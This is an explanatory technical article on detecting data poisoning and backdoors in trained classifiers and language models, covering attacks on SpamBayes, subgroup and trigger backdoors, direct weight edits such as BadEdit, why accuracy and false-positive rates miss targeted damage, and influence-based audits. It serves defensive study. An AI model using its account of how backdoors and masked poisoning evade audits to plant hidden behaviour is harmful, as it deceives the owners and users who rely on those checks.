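# Detecting targeted damage in trained models by inspecting their components

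## What is targeted damage, and what is a component?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Anyone who can alter the examples, or the numbers a computer derives from them, can alter the behaviour. Targeted damage is a deliberate change that makes a model fail on inputs the attacker chooses while it works normally on the rest. Most testing relies on aggregate metrics, which average results over a whole test set, so failures on a small group of inputs barely change them. The alternative is to inspect components, which are parts of a model or its training data that someone can examine separately. A component check scores each component and flags the unusual ones.

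### A spam filter

A spam filter is a classifier, which means it assigns each input to one of a few classes, here spam and legitimate mail. SpamBayes is an open-source filter simple enough to follow by hand. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes how it works and how to break it.

SpamBayes is trained on correctly labelled emails. For each word, it compares how common the word is in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose "invoice" occurs in 10% of the spam and 30% of the legitimate mail. Its raw score is 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25, on a scale where 0 indicates legitimate mail and 1 indicates spam. SpamBayes then moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value. These word scores are the filter's parameters, the numbers that training produces and the finished program stores. When a new email arrives, SpamBayes takes at most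 150 words with extreme scores and combines their scores into one message score. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure".

To find out how good the filter is, its owner needs a test set of labelled emails that weren't used in training. The owner also has to retrain the filter every week or so because spam changes. Retraining gives an attacker a chance to influence the filter, since anybody can send the owner an email.

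### Four kinds of damage

The crudest attack makes the spam filter unreliable for everyone who uses it. Nelson and colleagues call it a dictionary attack: the attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words, the owner correctly labels them as spam, and the next retraining raises the spam score of every one of those words. With about 100 such emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A user would soon notice, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal this kind of general decline.

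An attacker can also target a subgroup, such as all mail from firms in one town. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this kind of attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Adding 126 training examples produced a 74% error rate on one subgroup, while accuracy on everything else stayed close to that of a clean model. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which members of the subgroup the model will see, or to alter them. Larger models seem to be markedly more vulnerable to subgroup attacks, based on 1,626 poisoning experiments in *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024).

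Damage can be even narrower, causing failure on one chosen input. For example, a contractor who wants a rival's bid to go to the victim's spam folder could send the victim spam containing the rival's name, products and staff. Nelson and colleagues simulated this "focused attack" against 20 legitimate emails, adding 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification in 60% of cases.

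A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern, a word or a topic. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) gives the example of a spam filter. The attacker adds an invisible pixel or an odd character to typical spam emails and gets them into the training set with the label "not spam". The filter learns to associate the mark with that label. The attacker can then get most spam through by adding the mark, while the filter classifies unmarked mail as before. Backdoors overlap a little with subgroup attacks, because some backdoors use a natural feature, such as a red car in a photograph, as the trigger.

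Targeted damage includes subgroup failures, single-input failures and backdoors, but not a general loss of performance. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared general and targeted damage on images of handwritten digits. When they gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels, the accuracy of a simple linear classifier fell from 90% to 83%. When they used the same share of images to plant a backdoor triggered by a small white square, accuracy stayed at 90% and the trigger worked on 99% of the images that carried it.

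### Two routes into a model

All of these attacks work by poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples. Poisoning also happens outside laboratories. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018 by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam".

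The other route is for someone with access to the stored model to change its weights (the usual name for a neural network's parameters) directly, rather than through training examples. For SpamBayes, this would mean opening the file of word scores and setting one close to zero. Large networks take more work, but perhaps less than one would expect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes a method called BadEdit, which needs 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts to work out a change to a language model's weights. The resulting backdoors often succeeded nearly 100% of the time, with negligible loss of ordinary performance. NIST calls such direct changes "model poisoning", which is slightly confusing because the model's original training set may be clean.

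Reese and colleagues also mention backdoors in a network's architecture, meaning how its parts are connected. TrojAI excluded these because a buyer can compare the architecture with the published design.

### Counting failures

The basic metrics all come from counts. Here is an invented test of a spam filter with a backdoor:

| Test emails | Number | Flagged as spam | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
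| Legitimate, no mark | 600 | 12 | 588 |
| Spam, no mark | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| Spam with the hidden mark | 200 | 4 | 196 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. On the 1,000 unmarked emails, it is (588 + 380) / 1,000, or 96.8%. This is the clean accuracy, because none of these emails contains the trigger. Recall is the share of real spam that the filter flags, which is 380 / 400, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate emails that the filter flags, which is 12 / 600, or 2%.

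The attack success rate is the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Here it is 196 / 200, or 98%. Only spam is counted, because a legitimate email would get through with or without the mark. Khan and Abusaqer likewise leave out images that already belong to the attacker's preferred class. The baseline for comparison is 5%, the share of unmarked spam this filter lets through, so a 5% success rate would be no evidence of a backdoor.

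*The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020), which describes a tool for building backdoored models, calls for measuring performance on all clean data (the top two rows of the table combined), on triggered data (the bottom row), and on clean examples of the classes that the attacker triggered (the middle row). The last measurement can reveal a backdoor that has also damaged the model's handling of ordinary spam.

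AUC, the area under the ROC curve, usually describes the damage detector, and the items it scores may be whole models. It is the probability that the detector scores a random damaged item above a random clean one. Suppose a detector scores three damaged models and four clean ones, and the clean models get 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Damaged model | Score | Clean models with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
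| A | 0.9 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 0.6 | 4 of 4 |
| C | 0.4 | 3 of 4 |

The damaged model scores higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons, so the AUC is about 0.92. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) explains that an AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1.0 means perfect separation. TrojAI first used a measure that penalized badly calibrated probabilities, even from detectors whose yes-or-no answers were mostly right, and later made AUC its main measure.

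AUC doesn't specify the threshold for raising an alarm. If the owner of this detector raises the alarm at any score above 0.35, it catches all three damaged models but wrongly flags one clean model in four. That 25% is the damage detector's false-positive rate, which is separate from the spam filter's 2%.

Detectors that learn from examples need a separate test set, and each example is an entire model. TrojAI's evaluators trained 19,264 models over the programme, about half of them with backdoors. They released some for building detectors and kept the rest on closed servers for testing.

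### Three kinds of component

Parameters are the most direct thing to inspect. In SpamBayes, each parameter belongs to a word, so a person can read down the list and ask why a meaningless string of characters counts so strongly towards "legitimate". The parameters of a deep network have no such labels, and a single one seldom means anything by itself. There can also be billions of them, and the largest models in TrojAI had 9 billion. Checks on image networks therefore often work with channels, which are groups of weights that together respond to one pattern in the input.

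A support vector machine is a different sort of classifier. It separates two classes by a boundary with as wide a gap as possible on either side. Only some of the training examples, mostly those near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, determine where it runs. These are called support vectors, and the machine would draw the same boundary without the other examples. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed that an attacker can craft training examples that raise such a machine's error. A poisoned example has no effect unless it becomes a support vector or changes which other examples do, so the list of support vectors is a natural place to look for poisoning.

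A neighbourhood is a training example and the k examples closest to it, where the defender chooses a small k. Closeness depends on the feature space, the set of measurements that represents each email as a point. Two emails might be close because they share many words, or because a neural network processes them similarly. If all ten nearest neighbours of an email labelled "legitimate" are spam, someone should read that email to check its label. Unlike support vectors, neighbourhoods exist for any training set, whatever model is trained on it.

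### Auditing the data or auditing the model

A defender may want to know which training examples someone has poisoned, or whether a finished model is damaged. *SoK*, a review of 183 backdoor defences by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), treats these as separate tasks, called malicious sample detection and backdoor detection. Doing one doesn't accomplish the other, because someone can edit a model's weights after it was trained on clean data, and correctly detecting a backdoor doesn't identify the training examples that caused it.

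Auditing data requires access to the data and usually the labels. In an audit called Reject On Negative Impact, Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without each suspect email and counted the extra mistakes it caused on 50 other messages. This caught every dictionary-attack email and flagged no innocent ones. It failed on focused attacks because they harm the filtering of a future email, and that harm may not show in the messages at hand. So an audit that examines examples one at a time can still miss targeted damage if the score it gives each example is an average.

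Buyers of a finished model often have no training data to audit. That was TrojAI's reason for concentrating on the model itself, and nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed likewise apply after training. They describe the defender's access as white-box (weights, training process and data), black-box (only inputs and outputs) or grey-box, which covers everything in between. A buyer with the weights but no training data is a grey-box defender. The requirements look roughly like this:

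| Method | Training data | Weights | Other models | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods | Yes | Only if the model supplies the feature space | No | No |
| Support vectors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Parameters or channels alone | No | Yes | No | No |
| Parameters against a reference model | No | Yes | One clean model | No |
| Detector trained on example models | No | Yes | Many, clean and damaged | No |
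| Measuring attack success rate | No | No | No | Yes |

The last row tests the model's behavior rather than its components. A defender who has the trigger can run the model on triggered inputs and count how often the attack succeeds. The other rows are for defenders who don't have the trigger and must look for traces of the damage in the components. Many methods also need a few trusted clean inputs, which Abad and colleagues call a standard assumption in the field.

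A reference model, one known to be clean, helps most when the suspect model started as a copy of it. Reese and colleagues found detection significantly easier in that case, because the defender can examine just the difference between the two. Two networks trained from scratch start with different random weights, so most of the difference between them is unrelated to damage. For a spam filter that retrains weekly, the natural reference is last week's version. Bursztein recommends running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic to see how much has changed, but this compares their outputs rather than their components, and it assumes that last week's filter was clean.

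Neither kind of audit can show whether damage was intentional. Reese and colleagues report that a network that keeps getting one class wrong may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and that confusing the two caused false alarms throughout TrojAI.

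## Why can a damaged model pass accuracy and false-positive checks?

Accuracy is an average, and a small group has little weight in it. Suppose a group makes up a share β of the test set, and the model is right on a share r of that group and a share s of everything else. Then

accuracy = β × r + (1 − β) × s

If an attacker lowers r to r′ and leaves s unchanged, accuracy falls by β × (r − r′). Since r can't be above 1 and r′ can't be below 0, the fall is at most β. Damage to a group that makes up 1% of the test set can therefore lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the model gets every member wrong. This holds for any model and any method of attack, as long as the damage is limited to that group.

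How much a model's failure on a group affects the overall score depends on the group's share of the test set, which may differ from its share of the training data or of real use. Collecting more test examples of a rare group therefore makes a failure on it more visible in the overall score.

### Trucks that sound like cars

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, attacked a neural network that identifies vehicles by their sound. The dataset had about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, 84.4% of them of cars and 2.7% of trucks. Dahme relabeled 48 truck recordings as cars. The network trained on this data classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, but its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as the clean network's.

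The 95.7% is an average over only three training runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 88% to 100%. The 48 labels are 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set, so the attacker needs control over about a quarter of the class. The paper also reports a run with 192 relabelled trucks, which is more than the training set supposedly contained. Dahme, the sole author, is a partner at the investment firm Hack VC and proposes cryptographic signatures on training data as the remedy.

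The unchanged accuracy is also a little odd. If the clean network had recognized every truck, the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points (95.7% of 2.7%), assuming trucks were as common in the test set as in the whole dataset. Either the damaged network did better on other vehicles, or the clean one was already bad at trucks. Dahme reports that the clean network mislabeled almost no trucks as cars, but not how many trucks it labeled correctly. A program that always answered "car" would score about 84%, only three points below the clean network, so the clean network can't have been very good at the rarer vehicles. The study fits the limit derived above, but it's hard to say how much truck recognition the 48 labels destroyed.

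### How small a drop can a tester notice?

An accuracy score is uncertain because a different random test set would give a slightly different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For n test items and accuracy p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 10,000 items and 95% accuracy, that is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points.

Now suppose an attacker reduces the model's recall on one group from 90% to zero:

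| Group's share of test set | Items in group | Extra errors | Drop in accuracy | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 9 points | 41 |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 0.9 points | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 0.09 points | 0.4 |

A tester who knows the clean model's accuracy could notice the loss of the 1% group but couldn't tell the loss of the 0.1% group from noise. The test set would need about 530,000 items for that 0.09-point drop to equal three standard errors.

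Testing an old and a new model on the same items removes much of this uncertainty, but randomness in training adds more. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. A drop of 0.09 points would therefore be routine, though a drop of 0.9 points would be unusual.

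Most of that variation was luck with the particular test images. Jordan split the test set in two and found that the networks scoring in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. So a larger test set would reduce this noise too.

A larger test set doesn't help when some training runs really do produce worse models. This can happen when developers fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed. The resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which is about twice the sampling error they give for a test of that size. The buyer of a model has only one run, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting a difference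 of 3.2 points between two training methods would take about 40 runs of each. The same formula gives about 500 runs of each for a difference of 0.9 points.

Three runs give only rough estimates of the noise, which varies greatly between tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compares five seeds on standard language tasks. Its reported variances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.3 points on the steadiest task and 4.3 on the least steady. Dahme describes a loss of 2.9 points as smaller than the variation between training runs. That would be true for the Greek model but not for Jordan's photographs. A tester therefore has to measure the variation for the model in question before dismissing a drop as noise.

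### Failures that never come up in testing

A rare failure may not occur in the test set. If a damaged model fails in a particular way on a fraction q of random inputs, the probability that n independent tests all miss the failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs to reduce that probability to 5%, which takes about 3/q tests (3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded). If the failure affects one email in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 emails, and if it affects one in a million, about three million.

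Even if the planted failure shows up in those 3,000 tests, testers may not recognize it. A model with 95% accuracy would make about 150 ordinary mistakes, and the single planted one might look just like them.

With a backdoor, q can be zero, because the attacker can choose a trigger that no ordinary input contains, such as a meaningless string of characters. No number of ordinary tests will then reveal the backdoor. An owner who doesn't know the trigger sees only the 96.8% accuracy on unmarked mail and can't fill in the bottom row of the spam-filter table in the previous section, where 98% of the marked spam got through.

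Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, tried a wider range of checks on clean data. They planted backdoors in world models, which are learned simulators that predict how a scene will change after an action and in which a robot's controller can practise. On a simulated walking task, controllers trained on a backdoored world model scored 961 on average, against 958 for those trained on a clean one. When the researchers added a small patch to the camera image, the score fell to 42. In a comparison using clean world models, the controller scored 940 with or without the patch, so the patch alone didn't cause the fall.

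They then compared four backdoored world models with seven clean ones on checks that a buyer could run, such as how accurately the model reconstructs an image or predicts the next one. Three of the four were within the clean models' normal range on every check, and the fourth was clearly an outlier. Four models are too few to say how often such checks would work. Some of the attacks also visibly hurt performance without the trigger. On a four-legged walking task, the score fell from 697 to 519, which a buyer who knew a clean model's score would surely notice.

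### What the false-positive rate leaves out

The spam filter in the previous section wrongly flagged 12 out of 600 legitimate emails, a false-positive rate of 2%. If an attacker makes the filter miss another 100 spam emails, the rate stays at 2% because it is calculated only from legitimate emails. The attack may even lower the rate if it makes the filter more likely to classify emails as legitimate, because the filter may then flag fewer legitimate ones.

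Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, measured this in a classifier that separates malicious programs from harmless ones. Security companies retrain such classifiers continually on newly collected files. The researchers disguised malicious files by adding entries to the list of outside functions that each program uses, and put them into the training data with the label "harmless". With a poisoning rate of 2.85%, the classifier changed as follows:

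| Measure of the malware classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94.7% | 86.0% |
| False-positive rate | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 92.6% |
| AUC | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Threshold for calling a file malicious | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The share of malware that got past the classifier rose from 5.3% to 14.0%. An owner who watched only the false-positive rate would have thought the classifier had improved.

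This AUC describes the malware classifier, not a damage detector, and doesn't depend on the threshold. It hardly changed while the threshold rose, so most of the lost recall probably came from the stricter threshold, and the owner might have recovered much of that recall by lowering the threshold.

Accuracy fell by 3.2 points, but only because half of the test files were malicious. If malware had made up 1% of the test files, with the same recall and false-positive rate as in the table, accuracy would have risen from 96.8% to 98.9%. The harmless files that the classifier no longer flagged would have far outnumbered the extra malware it missed. Accuracy would have risen with any share of malware below about a fifth.

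This attack targeted malware detection in general rather than a chosen group of files, and Dolejš and colleagues ran it once, on a reduced set of 12,500 files. It also relied on wrong labels. Performance remained stable when the disguised files were correctly labeled in the training data. Heavier disguises did less harm, and recall stayed at about 93%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SpamDam*, found a similar pattern in a text-message spam filter when they added harmless tweets labelled as spam to its training data. When the number of tweets equalled 1% of the spam examples (a 1% poisoning rate), recall fell from 99.53% to 98.11%, so the filter missed four times as much spam. The false-positive rate, which such mislabelling would be expected to raise, went only from 7.49% to 7.99%. It was lower than the clean filter's at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 45%, but rose to 26% at 50%.

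Some attackers want to cause false positives. Li and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made the filter mark legitimate messages as spam if they contained a particular brand name. The false-positive rate can reveal this kind of damage if the test set includes the targeted messages, but the limit from the start of this section still applies, with β now the share of legitimate messages that are targeted.

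With 1% poisoning, the brand-name backdoor worked on up to 54% of the messages and lowered overall accuracy by 1.58 points. Li and colleagues call this stealthy, which seems generous. The clean filter was wrong on only 1.09% of messages, so a loss of 1.58 points more than doubles its errors. But the owner couldn't tell from the drop that somebody had planted a backdoor, because poisoning with the same proportion of ordinary tweets, with no brand name added, lowered accuracy by almost as much, 1.39 points.

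### When totals do change

Aggregate metrics usually reveal general damage during testing or after release, though NIST points out that the owner may want to find it sooner. When Khan and Abusaqer gave random wrong labels to 5% of their training images of digits, a simple linear classifier lost 2.4 points of accuracy. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one point even with 20% wrong labels. The forest's small loss correctly reflected how little harm the poisoning had done.

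Targeted attacks are harder to detect because they avoid this general loss of performance, according to *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025). They can still change a total if the target group is large or if the damage spreads beyond that group. Noticing the change then requires comparing the right total with a trustworthy figure for the clean model.

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of total matters. The study simulated ten water-treatment sites that jointly trained a detector of attacks on their equipment, using sensor data from a small working purification plant built for research. Each site trained on its own data and sent only the resulting weight changes to a central server, which averaged them. Three sites were malicious and trained on recordings of certain attacks as if these were normal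 operation.

One of their measures was F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and is low if either is low. Over 20 runs, the shared detector's average F1 was 0.771 without the malicious sites and 0.773 with them, while its recall on the chosen attacks fell from 19.8% to 13.3%. This drop hardly affected F1 because normal operation made up 88% of the test recording and the detector still caught other attacks about as often as before. Even before poisoning, though, the detector missed four fifths of the chosen attacks. Nijsse and colleagues also report a larger loss of recall, 11.7 points, but that figure averages only the 11 runs in which recall fell by at least one point.

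The researchers rightly conclude that a defender relying on F1 would think the detector was sound. But the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds, fell from 0.797 to 0.780. Its standard deviation between runs was only about 0.005, so a tester who tracked it would have had good reason to investigate. However, the size of the drop didn't indicate the amount of harm. On data from a second water system, where the researchers did only three runs, the area fell from 0.348 to 0.305 while recall on the chosen attacks stayed almost the same.

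In the malware study, by contrast, accuracy at the threshold fell, but the measure that doesn't depend on the threshold didn't change. A tester who doesn't know the attack can't know in advance which overall measure to watch.

### Measuring each class separately

An obvious improvement is to report recall for every class. The loss of a 1% class, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.9 points in the earlier example, then appears as a fall in that class's recall from 90% to zero. If there are too many classes to read individually, the tester can average their recalls with equal weight, which gives macro-averaged recall. With K classes, the complete failure of one can lower this average by up to 1/K. Dahme's vehicle data has six classes, so trucks have a weight of 16.7% in macro-averaged recall, against about 2.7% in accuracy. Dahme states that scores for each class would reveal the relabelled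 trucks but not a backdoor, without giving measurements for either.

Results for smaller groups are noisier. For a class with 90% recall, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 test items and 9.5 with 10. A fall from 90% to zero is obvious even with 10 items, but a fall to 75% isn't. Checking many classes also produces false alarms. If a tester checks 100 healthy classes and flags any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, the tester will flag about five of them.

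Even a real collapse in one class doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. In one test, Kirouane and Petrocheilos used logic questions whose answer is "true", "false" or "unknown". With identical training data, a change of seed alone reduced one model's recall on the "true" questions from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it began answering "unknown" instead. Retraining with several seeds would help to separate such accidents from poisoning, but it requires the training data and enough compute.

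Recall for a class is an average, so damage to a subgroup can lower it by at most that subgroup's share of the class. In a spam filter's test set, for example, mail from firms in one town isn't a separate class and may be a tiny part of the legitimate mail. An attack on such a subgroup can pass a check of every class unless someone labels the subgroup and tests it separately.

Backdoored models can pass these checks because a clean test set doesn't contain the trigger, however finely a tester divides it. Khan and Abusaqer measured accuracy and macro-averaged F1 on images of digits and clothing. Their simple linear digit classifier had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.899 after clean training and 0.896 after they used 20% of the training images to plant a backdoor. They tested only 2,000 images with one seed, so a difference this small is not meaningful. In all 18 of their backdoored models, the trigger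 worked on at least 96.7% of the images that carried it. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.3 points, in a linear support vector machine that had classified 76.7% of the clothing images correctly before the attack.

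## Do the coefficients of a simple model reveal tampering?

In the simplest models, each parameter, called a coefficient, corresponds to something a person can name, such as a word in an email or a column in a table. Poisoning can change how these models behave only by changing their coefficients, so the evidence must be in the coefficients. But it is hard to distinguish from the changes that ordinary new data causes.

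### How attack emails move a word's score

SpamBayes starts with a word's raw score p, which compares how common the word is in spam and in legitimate mail. It then calculates

score = (s × x + N × p) / (s + N)

Here N is the number of training emails that contain the word, x is the preset value, and s controls how much the preset value counts.

Suppose x is 0.5, s is 1, and the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails. The name of a rival firm, "Harlow", occurs in ten legitimate emails and no spam, so p is 0 and the score is 0.5 / 11, or about 0.05. An attacker now sends 100 emails containing the name, and the owner correctly labels them as spam. "Harlow" then occurs in about 2% of the spam and 0.2% of the legitimate mail, and its score jumps to 0.90. A common word hardly moves:

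| Word | Spam containing it | Legitimate mail containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harlow", used in the attack | 0 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| "invoice", used in the attack | 500 | 1,500 | 0.250 | 0.282 |
| "invoice", not used in the attack | 500 | 1,500 | 0.250 | 0.246 |

Nelson and colleagues saw the same pattern when they plotted the word scores of three target emails before and after a focused attack. The scores of words in the attack emails typically rose a lot, and the other scores fell slightly. They also show that raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message containing it, which is why the dictionary attack includes so many words.

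The dictionary attack is easy to notice. It caused 36% of legitimate mail to be misclassified, and when the attack emails were 2% of the training messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the other emails together. Nelson and colleagues measured the focused attack's effect only on the target emails, so its effect on overall error is unknown. That effect was probably small, because the attack needs to affect only the words in one email.

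An owner who compared this week's word scores with last week's would see that the score for "Harlow" had jumped. But 100 genuine spam emails about a firm called Harlow would move the score by the same amount, because the score depends only on counts. The owner can use the comparison to decide which words to investigate, but can't determine from it whether anyone attacked the filter.

### Testing each email by the mistakes it causes

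Reject On Negative Impact, the audit that trains small filters with and without a suspect email, compares the filters' classification results instead of their word scores. In the first test, adding any dictionary-attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no non-attack spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. This difference was enough to separate the attack emails from the other spam perfectly, but each filter was trained on only 20 messages.

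In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) ran a larger test, with 100 messages to train each small filter and 100 to check it. They rejected an email if it lowered accuracy on spam or on legitimate mail by three standard deviations more than the typical change. This again caught every dictionary-attack email, but it also wrongly rejected 2.8% of legitimate mail and 3.1% of non-attack spam.

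Against focused attacks, whose harm may not show in the messages used for checking, the audit rejected only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Most of the targets still went astray:

| Share of the target's words in the attack | Targets classified as legitimate, no audit | Targets classified as legitimate, with audit |
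|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

These attacks made up 1% of a training set of about 1,000 emails, or roughly ten emails. At the measured rates, the audit would reject two or three of these, even if the attacker knew every word. It would also reject about 30 innocent emails. Losing the innocent emails did little harm. In a test without any attack, the filter's recall on spam rose from 80% to 87%, while the share of legitimate mail it classified correctly fell from 97% to 95%. However, the audit made training about 100 times slower.

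### Measuring the change in each coefficient

Statisticians have an older method that looks at the coefficients directly. It comes from linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. The weights are the coefficients, and training picks the ones that minimize the sum of squared errors. DFBETA is the change in each coefficient when someone deletes example i and fits the model again:

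DFBETAᵢ = b − b₍₋ᵢ₎ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

In this formula, b holds the coefficients fitted to all the data and b₍₋ᵢ₎ those fitted without example i. X is the table of features, xᵢ is its row for example i, and eᵢ is that example's residual, the true value minus the prediction. The leverage hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ measures how unusual the example's features are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives the effect of deleting each example without refitting the model. An example changes the coefficients a lot if it has a large residual, high leverage or both.

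Cook's distance summarizes the effect on all the coefficients in one number. With p coefficients and an estimated error variance s², it is

Dᵢ = eᵢ²hᵢ / (p s²(1 − hᵢ)²)

A common rule of thumb is to investigate any example whose distance is above 1.

Many other models have no exact shortcut, but influence functions give an approximation. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, describe a version that estimates how much deleting a training example would change the model's loss on one test example. (Loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is.) The estimate is

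(1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

where n is the number of training examples, ∇L is the gradient, meaning the rate at which an example's loss changes with each parameter, and H is the curvature of the average training loss. The approximation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom.

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into the probability of a class. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) proves that logistic regression has exactly one best set of coefficients if training includes the usual penalty on large coefficients. Training twice with the same data and settings therefore gives the same coefficients, apart from rounding. The random variation that makes two neural networks hard to compare doesn't arise, so any difference beyond rounding between two such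 models comes from their data or settings.

### How two poisoned examples hide each other

The simplest regression is a line through the origin, y = bx. Suppose the honest examples are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), so the slope b should be 1, and an attacker adds two copies of (10, 0). The fitted slope is the sum of x × y divided by the sum of x², which is 14 / 214, or 0.065. Deleting examples has these effects:

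| Deleted | New slope | Size of change | Influence-function estimate of the change | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.061 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| (2, 2) | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.02 |
| (3, 3) | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| One copy of (10, 0) | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.22 |
| Both copies of (10, 0) | 1.000 | 0.935 | – | – |

Deleting both poisoned examples restores the slope to 1, but deleting either one moves it by only 0.057, not much more than deleting the clean example (3, 3). The remaining copy still pulls the line down, an effect statisticians call masking. If the attacker had added only one copy, deleting it would have changed the slope by 0.877, about 12 times as much as deleting (3, 3), and its Cook's distance would have been 21. With both copies present, each has a Cook's distance of 0.22, well below the usual threshold.

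With a third copy of the poisoned example, deleting the honest point (3, 3) changes the slope more than deleting one of the copies does. The influence function already ranks (3, 3) first with two copies, because it leaves out the division by 1 − hᵢ and so underestimates the effect of examples with high leverage. Residuals are even more misleading, since the line fitted with two copies misses each poisoned example by 0.65 and the three honest ones by 0.93, 1.87 and 2.80. Scores based on deleting a single example therefore fail against groups, which most poisoning attacks use. Exact copies are easy to find, but slightly different examples would also mask each other.

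There are too many groups of examples to delete each one in turn. A training set of 10,000 examples has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, finding the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives one chosen input the wrong class. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their program calculates upper and lower bounds instead. In one example, it found that changing two labels out of thousands was enough for a handwritten 0 to be classified as a 4. The result measures how vulnerable a dataset is and doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with it, but Gupta and colleagues suggest that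 a person contesting a decision could check the labels the program picks out.

Hammoudeh and Lowd found a related problem with influence scores in neural networks. An example that the model already predicts confidently has a low loss and a small gradient, so it gets a low score even if it belongs to a group that caused the prediction. In one experiment, they added 150 handwritten zeros to 10,000 other training images, and existing methods failed to rank those zeros as influential when the network classified new zeros. Rescaling the scores to remove the effect of low loss increased the area under the precision–recall curve by up to 25 times.

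The detector looks for predictions that depend on an unusual number of highly influential training examples. It often found all the poisoned examples without flagging clean ones. Because it examines one prediction at a time, it seems better at detecting focused attacks than an audit of average accuracy would be. However, the defender has to choose which predictions to examine, and with a spam filter, they have to wait for the target email to arrive.

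### Defences that discard suspicious examples

Several defences for linear regression try to find whole groups of poisoned examples. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model and keeps only the examples with the smallest errors for the next fit. Suppose it starts from the line fitted to all five points above and is told to discard two of them. It keeps both copies of (10, 0) and (1, 1), discards (2, 2) and (3, 3), and ends with a slope of 0.005, which is worse than the 0.065 without any defence. It could have found the right answer from a better starting point, since a line fits the three honest examples perfectly.

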